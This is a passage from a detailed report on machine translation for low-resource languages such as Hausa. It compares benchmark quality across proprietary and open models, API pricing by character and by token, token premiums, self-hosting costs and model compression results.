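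A bigger problem is that all the test text comes from Bible translations on the YouVersion platform, which some of the models may have seen in training. Siwu, a small language, had the highest average score across all the models (25.7), ahead of the much more widely spoken Twi (21.8). Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of each Bible translation affects the scores. Memorised verses could also raise them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would translate a patient leaflet. The paper also does not make clear whether the models translated into the Ghanaian languages or only from them, which could change the scores a good deal.

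A translation-specialised model can do worse than a general one outside the languages it was tuned for. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) tested open systems on about 1,000 FLORES+ sentences. From English into Esperanto, the general model Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4 on chrF++, compared with 47 for Tower-Plus-9B and 28.3 for TowerInstruct-7B, both translation-specialised models. TowerInstruct, which its developers had tuned for ten high-resource languages, often failed to write Esperanto at all and mixed in other languages.

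From Esperanto into English, however, Tower-Plus-9B scored 64.6 to Llama's 62.9, so its weakness was in writing Esperanto. The Tower models also started from different general models than Llama 3.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. TranslateGemma and Gemma 3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a foundation and a size. In the BOUQuET results, TranslateGemma scored 22.1 from English into low-resource languages and Gemma 3 scored 24. This loss is much smaller than Tower's, so tuning for translation need not do serious harm to a model's other languages.

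NLLB-200, which is also specialised but was trained on Esperanto, beat all of these models. The largest version tested scored 59.9 for translation into Esperanto. The clinic should therefore check a model's list of languages before its label. Esperanto is unusual in having over 380,000 Wikipedia articles and a very regular grammar, so models could do worse in a language with less text.

### Small models trained for the language

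Given a few thousand suitable translated sentences, a small open model can translate nearly as well as a proprietary one. In *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on scientific text in Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yorùbá and isiZulu. Science communicators wrote plain-language summaries of 230 papers, and professional translators translated the summaries, coining terms where a language had none.

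The team fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model on 5,792 of the sentences and tested it on 970 others. They gave GPT-5.4 ten example translations in its prompt. The scores below come from a version of COMET trained on human ratings of African-language translations.

| Language | English into it: NLLB | English into it: GPT-5.4 | Into English: NLLB | Into English: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
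| Amharic | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Hausa | 63.3 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| Luganda | 70.0 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Northern Sotho | 70.7 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Yorùbá | 67.3 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| isiZulu | 66.0 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

Fine-tuned NLLB is within one point of GPT-5.4 in seven of the twelve directions and one point behind on average. Fine-tuning accounts for only part of this performance, since NLLB already supported all six languages and averaged 65.9 before tuning, compared with 67.3 after. Tuning helped most from English into Yorùbá, where the score rose from 61.9 to 67.3, and made no difference from English into Northern Sotho or isiZulu.

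The kind of training text matters as well. When Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB on news, its score for translating into Hausa on the scientific test fell from 61.9 to 55.7. A few thousand sentences from leaflets would help the clinic more than a larger amount of news text.

The two systems are further apart on chrF. GPT-5.4 scored 28.1 for translation into Yorùbá and 56.4 for Luganda, while the fine-tuned NLLB scored 17.5 and 50.8. NLLB led by 66.3 to 63 for Hausa, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on COMET, so neither has a clear advantage for Hausa sentences of this kind.

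Tiny Aya, which is small enough to run on a phone, also needs fine-tuning before it is competitive. When translating into Hausa, its global version scored 51.3 chrF with ten examples in the prompt and 60.9 after fine-tuning.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did not test NLLB on whole documents. Among the models they did test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest COMET average, at 48.3, and the best open model, TranslateGemma-12B, reached 44. They conclude that a model people can host themselves is competitive on documents and now outperforms the older GPT-4o, which scored about 32.

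Their chrF scores contradict this, with TranslateGemma averaging 38.4 on documents, GPT-4o 55.9 and GPT-5.4 63.6. The same paper warns that COMET can reward fluent text that departs from the source, so it recommends checking COMET against chrF. The proprietary models therefore look clearly better on documents. An NLLB user could split a leaflet into sentences, but the translation would be less consistent.

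Proprietary models also mistranslate specialised terms. LLM judges classed 77% to 80% of the accuracy errors in these models' document translations as mistranslations, and the rest as omissions or additions. Abdulmumin and colleagues say that mistranslations in scientific text typically replace a specialised term with a generic or wrong one. They also say that their own models should not be used for medical text without further validation.

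Singh and colleagues had about ten translators spend a total of 27,000 hours producing 110,000 sentences in Bhili, with Hindi and English equivalents. They used 108,000 of these to fine-tune a small NLLB model (600 million parameters) that had not previously been trained on Bhili.

| Direction | Fine-tuned NLLB, chrF++ | GPT-4.5 with ten examples, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi into Bhili | 42.3 | 31.2 |
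| English into Bhili | 35.2 | 27.1 |
| Bhili into Hindi | 60.6 | 49.7 |
| Bhili into English | 53.0 | 45.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than GPT-4.5 in all four directions. The fine-tuned model's lead of 8 to 11 points is too large to dismiss, but the test favours that model because the test sentences come from the same sources as its training data. When translating from Bhili into Hindi, a version trained only on government text scored 60.1 on similar text and 33.4 on school textbooks. The English sentences are machine translations from Hindi, so the results for English are less reliable than those for Hindi.

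Native speakers who reviewed a sample of the fine-tuned model's output found Gujarati words in the Bhili, invented content and missing information. Automatic scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings of Bhili output (0.20 to 0.25). The human raters did not score GPT-4.5, so it is unclear how much better the small model would seem to a Bhili reader.

### Which languages have a usable system

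These results can be read to mean that a proprietary model is the only realistic choice for many languages. A speaker of Dagbani or Ewe who needs a translation today cannot wait for someone to collect 100,000 sentences, and the proprietary models did best among the general models in the Ghanaian test. Proprietary models also improve without any work by the user. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on the scientific sentences from English into Amharic, and GPT-5.4 scored 66.6. The proprietary models also have a clear lead on whole documents in the six languages of AfriScience-MT.

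Moore and colleagues conclude that none of the 19 models they tested is yet reliable for translating Ghanaian languages at scale. They did not test NLLB or Google Translate, so their results cannot show that a general proprietary assistant is the best choice for the languages those two systems cover.

The other reading is that a small, locally controlled model can match a proprietary one once the data exist. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect this to access to knowledge. Much of Africa conducts science and higher education in English, French or Portuguese, which excludes people who speak only African languages. They argue that good scientific translation is possible with modest, openly available resources, and that open data, glossaries and models would let local teachers and researchers extend it. They also want developers to treat language communities as partners rather than sources of data.

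This reading holds best for Bhili, and for single sentences in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and isiZulu. It is weaker for Luganda and Yorùbá, where the gap in chrF is wider. Esperanto partly fits it. de Gibert and de Gibert trained a model with just 61 million parameters from scratch, and it scored 55.1 from English into Esperanto, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They did not compare it with commercial systems, so it is unclear whether it matches them. Their training set for that direction had 5 million sentence pairs, far more than most low-resource languages have.

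A project with "modest resources" can still require a lot of work. Abdulmumin and colleagues first planned to translate full papers, but dropped the plan when translators reported taking up to ten times as long as with ordinary text. Their small model also depends on NLLB, which Meta had already trained on all six languages at far greater expense.

I think fine-tuning an open model is a realistic option when suitable training data exists and a capable open model already covers the language or a close relative. Hausa meets these conditions, so the clinic can choose between GPT-5.4 and a fine-tuned NLLB, at least for separate sentences. For most of the 43 Ghanaian languages, a proprietary model with a human check is a more realistic starting point. The studies predate GPT-6.1 Sol and the other leading models of late 2026, so this may have changed.

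For many other languages, neither option works yet. Alastruey and colleagues estimated how well their models translate the Bible into English from 1,560 languages. They counted a language as passable if the translation conveyed the core meaning of most sentences. OMT-LLaMA reached that level for 440 languages, OMT-NLLB for 416 and the older NLLB-200 for 221. All three reached a stricter "good" level for only about 130. These figures are predictions from an automatic score, and they cover only Bible text and only translation into English, which is easier than translation from English.

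Models are worse at writing these languages than at reading them. In translation from English, other open models scored above near-random levels for only 300 to 400 of the same languages. The new models did so for about 1,200, although a translation that is better than random can still be useless.

Human ratings give a better idea of the translation quality people would get. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave OMT-LLaMA an average of 2.99 for translations from better-resourced languages into low-resource ones, compared with 1.61 for the strongest other open system. OMT-LLaMA's average is still well below 4, the score that Alastruey and colleagues call really good.

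In three of the 57 directions that people rated, most translations from both systems got the lowest score. These were Spanish into Tzotzil, Purepecha into Spanish, and Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script. Tzotzil and Purepecha are languages of Mexico. Kanuri is a major language of north-eastern Nigeria, so a clinic there could have a workable system for its Hausa leaflets but not for its Kanuri ones. The study did not test proprietary models, one of which might do better.

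Most users also cannot use the improved models, because as of March 2026 Meta had released its test collections but not the weights of OMT-LLaMA or OMT-NLLB. NLLB-200, which offers passable quality in 221 languages, remains available to download.

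## What translation by API costs

Conventional machine translation services, such as Google Cloud Translation, DeepL and Microsoft Translator, charge by the character, at list prices of about $10 to $25 per million characters of source text. Companies that sell access to language models, whether proprietary or open-weight, charge by the token, and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. On the cheapest of these models, translating a million characters of English into Hausa costs about $0.30 or less.

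### Charging by the character

Google charges $20 per million characters for its standard translation model, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing*. It counts only the source text, once for each target language, so 5,000 characters translated into two languages count as 10,000. Microsoft counts the same way, according to Microsoft Learn's *Character count and cost estimation for Azure Translate API*, and DeepL also charges only for the source text. Customers can therefore calculate the price before they send the text.

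Google and DeepL define a character as a Unicode code point, so an Amharic letter that takes three bytes to store counts as one character. Spaces also count, and a letter with two marks, such as the Yorùbá ẹ́, can count as two characters.

The rules for files and web pages can affect the bill more than the list price does. Google charges for the formatting tags in a web page, while DeepL leaves them out if the customer sets an option. DeepL also counts every Word, PowerPoint, Excel or PDF file as at least 50,000 characters. If the clinic has 200 leaflets of 5,000 characters each, DeepL would count 1 million characters if they are plain text but 10 million if they are Word files. AWS Marketplace's *DeepL API* lists a yearly plan at $312 that includes 12 million characters, with further text at $25 per million. The Word files would use most of that allowance. Google charges $0.08 a page for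 such files.

Google also sells translation by a language model, at $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million characters of output. If the translation is about as long as the source, the total is the same $20 per million source characters. A version that imitates the customer's example translations costs $25 per million characters for input and the same for output. A custom model trained on the customer's sentence pairs starts at $80 per million source characters, plus up to $300 for each training job.

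### Charging by the token

For language models, OpenAI explains the bill as the rate for each kind of token times the number of tokens, added together. Without any discounts, that is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

One million characters of English is roughly 170,000 words, or 250,000 tokens at about four characters per token. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. If the translation uses as many tokens as the source, translating the text costs 0.25 × $0.10 + 0.25 × $0.50, or $0.15.

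If the target language needs four times as many tokens as English, the input still costs $0.025, but the output grows to a million tokens and costs $0.50, for a total of about $0.53. If the language needs no extra tokens but thinking mode multiplies the output by five, the total is $0.65, because providers charge for reasoning as output.

With both effects combined, the output could reach 5 million tokens and the total cost about $2.53. The actual cost would probably be lower, since a model may reason in English, which takes fewer tokens.

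### The token premium

A language's token premium is the number of tokens in a text in that language divided by the number in the same text in English. A premium of 2 means that the text takes twice as many tokens as it does in English. The premium also depends on the tokenizer, so it varies from one model to another.

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Ahia and colleagues showed that such differences lead to unequal API bills. Tokenizers have since improved, but unevenly.

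*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences, using the tokenizers of models in wide use in September 2026. The median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many, so even a language with plenty of text costs noticeably more than English. Khmer ranged from 2.43 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer to 14.32 times with Mistral's.

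*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) covers more African languages. It uses 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. The table shows some of the study's results.

| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| isiZulu | 1.62 | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Igbo | 1.75 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
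| Hausa | 2.15 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| Yorùbá | 3.14 | 4.49 | 4.24 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.69 | 3.83 |

These tokenizers date from 2024, but Serval found that OpenAI kept o200k through its GPT-5 models and that DeepSeek's V4 models split text the same way as V3. Neither study covers GPT-6. Both researchers have a commercial interest, since Serval's company is developing a French tokenizer and Câmara's sells language models. Most of the tokenizers are public, though, so others can easily repeat the counts.

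The premium also depends on the kind of text. A legal declaration repeats formal words that a leaflet would rarely use. Câmara's figure for Yorùbá with OpenAI's tokenizer is 3.14, but *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), by Roy, Roy and Patel, found only 2.37 on programming lessons. The study also found a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with OpenAI's tokenizer and about 4.5 with the tokenizers of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. It suggests that commercial providers have put more effort into covering many languages.

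Token premiums depend on how each developer built its model's vocabulary more than on whether the model is open-weight, so a buyer has to check them model by model. Gemma 3 is open-weight, and it had the lowest premiums of all for Hindi (1.34) and Khmer in Serval's results. OpenAI's open-weight models use the same tokenizer as its GPT-5 models.

Serval also trained small tokenizers on French and English text, and raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Larger shares shortened the tokenized French only slightly more and made the tokenized English longer. A developer serving a hundred languages has to divide a limited vocabulary among them, so most will probably still have some premium.

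People who have a model's parameters can also try to repair its tokenizer after training. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added tokens for characters that a model otherwise splits into several pieces. In 12 low-resource languages, the small open model Llama 3.2 1B often ended up in a similar internal state whether it read text with the new tokens or the original ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee equally good translations. Someone who uses a proprietary model through an API cannot make this change.

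The clinic can measure its own premium in a few minutes by counting the tokens in the English and Hausa versions of the same leaflet. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free token counters.

### Who pays the premium

Under token billing, the customer pays for the extra tokens a language needs, and pays more for them when that language is the output. OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for input on their current models. With GPT-6 Luna and a Hausa token premium of 2.15, translating a million characters of English into Hausa costs $0.29, while translating the same content from Hausa into English costs $0.18. The clinic needs translation into Hausa, which is more expensive and, as the earlier evidence showed, worse in quality.

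Under character billing, someone translating from English pays the same for every target language. If Hausa takes more computation than French, the provider covers the extra cost or spreads it over all its customers.

Under character billing, the price of translating a text into English depends on the number of characters in the source, which also varies between languages. On Serval's news sentences, the French text had 18% more characters than the English and used 15% more tokens per character with OpenAI's tokenizer, which together give the token premium of 1.36 (1.18 × 1.15). A French customer therefore pays 18% more than an English one under character billing and 36% more for input under token billing. Petrov and colleagues had already pointed out that character billing does not remove the inequality.

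Character billing is fairer between languages, but the price difference is too large for that to be a reason to choose it. Even at the rate for Amharic, which has the highest premium in the table for OpenAI's tokenizer, GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.87 per million characters of English, compared with $20 for Google's standard service.

### Prices in late 2026

The next table converts both kinds of billing to the cost of translating one million characters of English source text. Token prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google, except those for hosted open models, which come from *Google AI pricing* on the comparison site LM Market Cap. Prices for Microsoft and Amazon come from Globalization Partners' *Best AI Translation Engines in 2026*.

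The figures for language models are based on four English characters per token, with thinking mode off and an instruction too short to affect the cost. The third column shows the cost when the output has as many tokens as the input. The fourth applies the Hausa premium of 2.15 to every model, although the true premium will differ from model to model.

| Service | List price per million | Cost, no premium | Cost, Hausa premium | Date of price |
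|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, hosted | $0.04 in, $0.08 out (tokens) | $0.03 | $0.05 | May 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | $0.12 in, $0.37 out (tokens) | $0.12 | $0.23 | May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 in, $0.50 out (tokens) | $0.15 | $0.29 | November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 in, $0.50 out (tokens) | $0.15 | $0.29 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 in, $1.50 out (tokens) | $0.44 | $0.87 | October 2026 |
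| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 in, $2.50 out (tokens) | $0.70 | $1.42 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 in, $3.75 out (tokens) | $1.13 | $2.20 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 in, $10 out (tokens) | $3.00 | $5.88 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 in, $20 out (tokens) | $6.00 | $11.75 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 in, $40 out (tokens) | $12.00 | $23.50 | November 2026 |
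| Microsoft Translator | $10 (source characters) | $10.00 | $10.00 | 2026 |
| Amazon Translate | $15 (source characters) | $15.00 | $15.00 | 2026 |
| Google Cloud Translation | $20 (source characters) | $20.00 | $20.00 | August 2026 |
| DeepL API | $25 (source characters) | $25.00 | $25.00 | June 2026 |

The figures for Claude are probably too low. Serval found that Anthropic's newer tokenizer, which Opus 5.5 uses, splits English into many more tokens than the others do, about 84,000 where OpenAI's produces 52,000. That would raise the cost of Opus 5.5 without a premium from $6 to about $9.70. Serval did not test Haiku 5.5. Because tokenizers differ, two models with the same price per token can cost quite different amounts for the same leaflet, so it is safer to compare the cost of a sample document.

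A cheap proprietary model can cost far less than a dedicated translation service. With the Hausa premium applied, Google's standard service costs nearly 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. Even GPT-6.2 Sol, a much stronger model, costs less than every conventional service in the table as long as thinking mode is off.

Paying more does not reliably get a better translation. At the prices in the table, DeepL costs about 200 times as much as hosted Gemma 4 31B. Gemma came close to DeepL in Cohere's tests, though those used texts that suit language models. For African languages, the best evidence on a cheap model comes from AfriScience-MT, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a high COMET average on whole documents. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are newer than the models in that study, so the clinic would have to test their Hausa translation itself.

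Thinking mode can reverse the order. If it used five times as many output tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $13 per million characters even without a token premium, more than Microsoft charges. Translation into Hausa would cost roughly $16 if the model reasoned in English and $27 if the reasoning grew along with the Hausa text. Tencent ran GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same prices, in thinking mode, so a customer who wants the quality in Tencent's results should budget for thinking too.

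Price differences between services matter more at high volume. Translating the clinic's 200 leaflets would cost $0.29 with GPT-6 Luna and $20 with Google's standard service, so the clinic should choose by quality. An organisation that translates a billion characters a month would pay about $290 a month with GPT-6 Luna or $20,000 with Google. Low API prices also raise the volume above which running one's own model is cheaper.

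Prices have fallen fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% on 30 July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. By the method above, translating a million characters without a premium cost about $1.75 before the cut and $0.35 after it. By November, the next Luna model had lowered this to $0.15. Axios names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, so open models may save money even for people who never use them.

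Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, when an introductory offer ends.

### Discounts for waiting and for repeated text

Leaflets are rarely urgent, and providers charge less for work that can wait. Anthropic and Google take 50% off input and output for batch requests, which they process when they have spare capacity. That lowers the price of Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.15 to about $0.08 per million characters. For GPT-6 Luna and several larger models, OpenAI offers 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

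Caching lowers the price of text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as an instruction or a glossary. The provider stores the result of processing that text and charges less for it whenever a later request begins with the same text. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-6 Luna and a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Suppose the clinic sends a 5,000-token glossary with each of its 200 leaflets. That adds a million input tokens, which cost $2 with GPT-6.2 Sol at the normal price and about $0.11 with caching, including a small surcharge for storing the glossary the first time. The requests have to follow one another fairly quickly, because OpenAI keeps the stored text for 30 minutes at that surcharge. Caching saves only about nine cents with GPT-6 Luna, so it matters mostly for expensive models and for long prompts full of example translations.

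The way a customer divides the text also affects the bill. If the clinic sent its million characters as 10,000 separate sentences, each with a 100-token instruction, the instructions would add a million input tokens and raise the cost from $0.29 to $0.39 with GPT-6 Luna, and from $5.88 to $7.88 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Sending whole leaflets is cheaper and gives the model the context around each sentence.

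Anthropic charges five times the usual price for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. An English text reaches that threshold at about 400,000 characters. If a Hausa text needs 2.15 times as many tokens as the same text in English, it reaches the threshold with less than half as much content. OpenAI and Anthropic also add 10% to keep processing in a particular region, which some public bodies may require.

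### Free allowances and consumer apps

Many small users never have to pay. Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools* lists 2 million free characters a month, which would cover all 200 of the clinic's leaflets in one month. Google gives 500,000 free characters a month, so the same job would take two months, and it excludes its language-model translation from the offer. DeepL describes a free API plan with 500,000 characters a month, while Toolradar (2026), a price-comparison site, lists a different free plan for developers, with a one-time credit of 1 million characters.

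Google also offers a free tier for several Gemini models, including both Flash-Lite versions, with lower limits on the number of requests. In exchange, Google uses the content to improve its products, which it does not do with paying customers' content. The clinic might accept that for a leaflet it is about to publish, but not for a letter about a patient.

Someone who only wants to read a letter or translate a leaflet does not need an API, because Google Translate and the main chat assistants have free apps or websites. DeepL's free web translator takes 1,500 characters at a time and three documents a month, according to Toolradar's *DeepL Pricing Calculator*, so a 5,000-character leaflet would have to be pasted in four parts. OpenAI lets people without a subscription use GPT-5.6 Terra in some of its products, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Developers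 pay $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for that model.

Many individual speakers therefore pay nothing for the translation itself, though they still need a phone, mobile data and a model that handles their language. The apps don't suit an organisation that has hundreds of texts to translate in the same way.

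## What it costs to run an open model on a server

Downloading an open-weight model is usually free, but the server that runs it costs money every hour, even when no one is using it. Renting one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that many companies use for language models, costs about $2,100 a month at late-November 2026 prices. That is less than Google's standard translation service would cost an organisation that translates more than about 106 million characters a month, but it is almost never less than the cost of the cheapest language models sold by API.

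### The formula

The machine is the most visible cost. Someone also has to install the software, restart it when it fails, apply security updates and test each new model before switching to it. An organisation that buys its machine pays for electricity too, which a rental price normally includes. The cost of a translation then depends on how fast the machine works and on its utilisation, the share of its capacity that people actually use:

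cost per million characters = hourly cost ÷ (million characters per hour × utilisation)

*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds measured on a single H100. A 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, made by the Athena Research Center in Greece, averaged 2,816 characters a second, or 10.1 million an hour, including the time to load the model.

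EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At the full-load rate of 10.1 million characters an hour, a million characters cost $0.29. They cost $2.91 at 10% utilisation and $29 at 1%, which is more than any of the conventional translation services charges.

Gowda and colleagues do not state whether they counted characters in the source or in the translation. The choice makes little difference for translation between Czech and German, but a Chinese translation has far fewer characters than its English source, so the true cost for Chinese could be quite different. The token premium also affects people who run their own model. With a premium of 2 for Hausa, the machine takes roughly twice as long to write a translation, so the cost roughly doubles.

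### The break-even volume

Over a 30-day month, the H100 costs $2,124 and can translate at most 7.3 billion characters at this speed. Dividing the monthly cost by an API's price per million characters gives the break-even volume, in millions of characters. The last column of the table adds an assumed $2,000 a month for a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year.

| API | Price per million characters | Break-even, machine only | Break-even with engineer |
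|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Translation | $20.00 | 106 million | 206 million |
| Microsoft Translator | $10.00 | 212 million | 412 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, thinking off | $3.00 | 708 million | 1.4 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna, thinking off | $0.15 | 14.2 billion | 27.5 billion |

The 106 million characters a month in the first row are about 18 million words, more than a hundred times the combined length of the clinic's 200 leaflets. A government translation office or a large website might translate that much, but the clinic won't.

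The volumes in the last row exceed the 7.3 billion characters a month that this machine and software can translate. A faster version of the same model from Microsoft's TahomaMT team averaged 5,591 characters a second, or about 14.5 billion a month. It would break even with GPT-6 Luna only if it ran at 98% of capacity all month with no staff costs.

These comparisons cover only price, and the systems don't translate equally well. Gemma 3 12B is an older model of moderate size, so a buyer who needs better translations might have to rent a bigger machine. Hosted open-weight models are a fairer comparison. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and much larger, costs about $0.12 per million characters from a hosting company, less than half the cost of running the smaller Gemma on one's own H100 at full load. Hosting companies can combine requests from many customers to keep their machines busy.

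For most organisations, saving money is a poor reason to run a server. Better reasons are that their text is too sensitive to send to an outside service, or that no company hosts the model they need, such as one they trained themselves.

### Rents have risen while API prices have fallen

Renting an H100 has become more expensive, even though the chip came out in 2022 and newer ones are replacing it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, customers had taken all the capacity that providers rent out without a contract.

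Prices also vary a good deal between providers. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At $4.50, renting one for a month costs $3,240, and the break-even volume against Google rises from 106 million to 162 million characters.

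Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest models several times over in the second half of 2026. Both trends raise the break-even volume, so anyone considering a server should redo the calculation with current prices.

Buyers avoid changes in rental prices but take on other costs. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, excluding the server. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive. At $30,000, the card alone costs as much as 14 months of continuous rental at $2.95 an hour.

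Electricity adds fairly little to the cost. If the card and its server together draw one kilowatt, and a kilowatt-hour costs $0.15, a month of continuous running costs $108. Electricity would cost more at a site that depends on a generator.

### Idle hours and half-empty batches

An office that translates only during a 40-hour week uses a rented machine for at most 24% of the week. That alone raises the cost of the 4-bit Gemma from $0.29 to $1.22 per million characters. Actual utilisation is usually lower still, because a service that people expect to respond immediately needs enough capacity for its busiest hour.

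A machine can also be busy and still waste most of its capacity. A GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, which takes much of the time. One read is enough to generate the next token of many translations at once, so a batch of 16 texts takes only a little longer than one. Gowda and colleagues measured this for Czech-to-German translation, excluding the time to load the model. The costs below again assume $2.95 an hour and a machine that is never idle.

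| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Texts at once | Characters per second | Cost per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena, 4-bit | 1 | 486 | $1.69 |
| Athena, 4-bit | 8 | 3,012 | $0.27 |
| TahomaMT, 8-bit | 1 | 354 | $2.31 |
| TahomaMT, 8-bit | 16 | 3,822 | $0.21 |
| TahomaMT, 8-bit | 256 | 12,670 | $0.06 |

With TahomaMT's version, translating one text at a time costs 36 times as much as translating 256 together. Gowda and colleagues suspect that some systems processed more texts at once than the stated number. If so, the real extra cost of small batches would be even larger.

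An organisation that doesn't need its documents translated immediately can therefore save money by translating them in batches. A live chat service with few users can't do this, so it will pay nearly as much per text as if it translated them one at a time, even when its machine looks fully occupied.

### Renting by the second

Some companies rent GPUs by the second and charge nothing when no work comes in. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists an H100 at $0.001192 a second, or $4.29 an hour. At 2,816 characters a second, the clinic's million characters would take about six minutes and cost $0.42, plus small charges for the CPU and memory.

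Customers pay a higher hourly rate for this flexibility. According to Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, an H100 that starts and stops with demand cost $5.89 an hour in early December 2026. One that runs until the customer switches it off cost $2.89 or $4.39, depending on the type. Renting by demand is therefore cheaper for anyone who would use the machine less than about half the time, or less than about three-quarters of the time if the alternative is the $4.39 type.

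The software also has to load the model each time the machine starts, and the customer pays for that time. If loading takes a minute, it adds seven cents when the clinic sends all its leaflets together. If the clinic sends each leaflet on a different day, it pays for 200 starts, and the total is about $15, roughly three-quarters of what Google charges.

The clinic's main expense would be staff. At the engineer's assumed rate, an hour of setup costs about $58, more than a hundred times as much as the machine time. GPT-6 Luna would translate the same leaflets for $0.29 with almost no setup.

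Someone who wants an always-on server can rent a smaller GPU. The 4-bit Gemma takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it doesn't need the H100's 80. Runpod rents an L4, which has 24 gigabytes, for $0.69 an hour, or $497 a month. At that price, the break-even volume against Google falls to 25 million characters a month. Gowda and colleagues did not test the L4, and it is certainly slower than an H100, but it would need to average only about ten characters a second to translate that much.

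### How developers shrink a model

Smaller models fit on cheaper machines and usually run faster. Developers have four main ways to shrink one:

- Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few values. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible values, and with 4 bits only 16, so the software also stores a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. Some methods run sample text through the model and adjust the remaining parameters to make up for the rounding.
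- Pruning removes parts of the network, such as whole layers, single neurons or some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.
- Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of parameters with the product of two narrow ones. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers, while tables of 4,000 by 500 and 500 by 4,000 hold 4 million between them. The product can only approximate the original.
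- Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

Pruning and factorization reduce the model's quality, so developers often train it further to recover some of the loss. Many teams combine several methods.

### The WMT26 compression task

The model compression task at the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation tested all of these on equal terms. In the main track, every team had to shrink Gemma 3 12B. In the other track, teams could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models translated Czech into German, and English into Simplified Chinese and Egyptian Arabic.

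Thirteen teams submitted complete, working systems, which the organisers ran on the same H100. The first edition had only three teams (Gaido, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression*).

The table shows some of the results. COMET-Kiwi is a version of COMET that scores a translation against the source text, without a reference translation, and higher is better. Sizes are in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. The values in the last column are calculated with the formula, assuming $2.95 an hour and full load.

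| System | Method | Size, GiB | Czech–German | English–Chinese | Characters per second | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None (16-bit) | 22.7 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 735 | $1.11 |
| TahomaMT | 8-bit | 10.7 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 5,591 | $0.15 |
| Athena | 4-bit | 7.1 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 2,816 | $0.29 |
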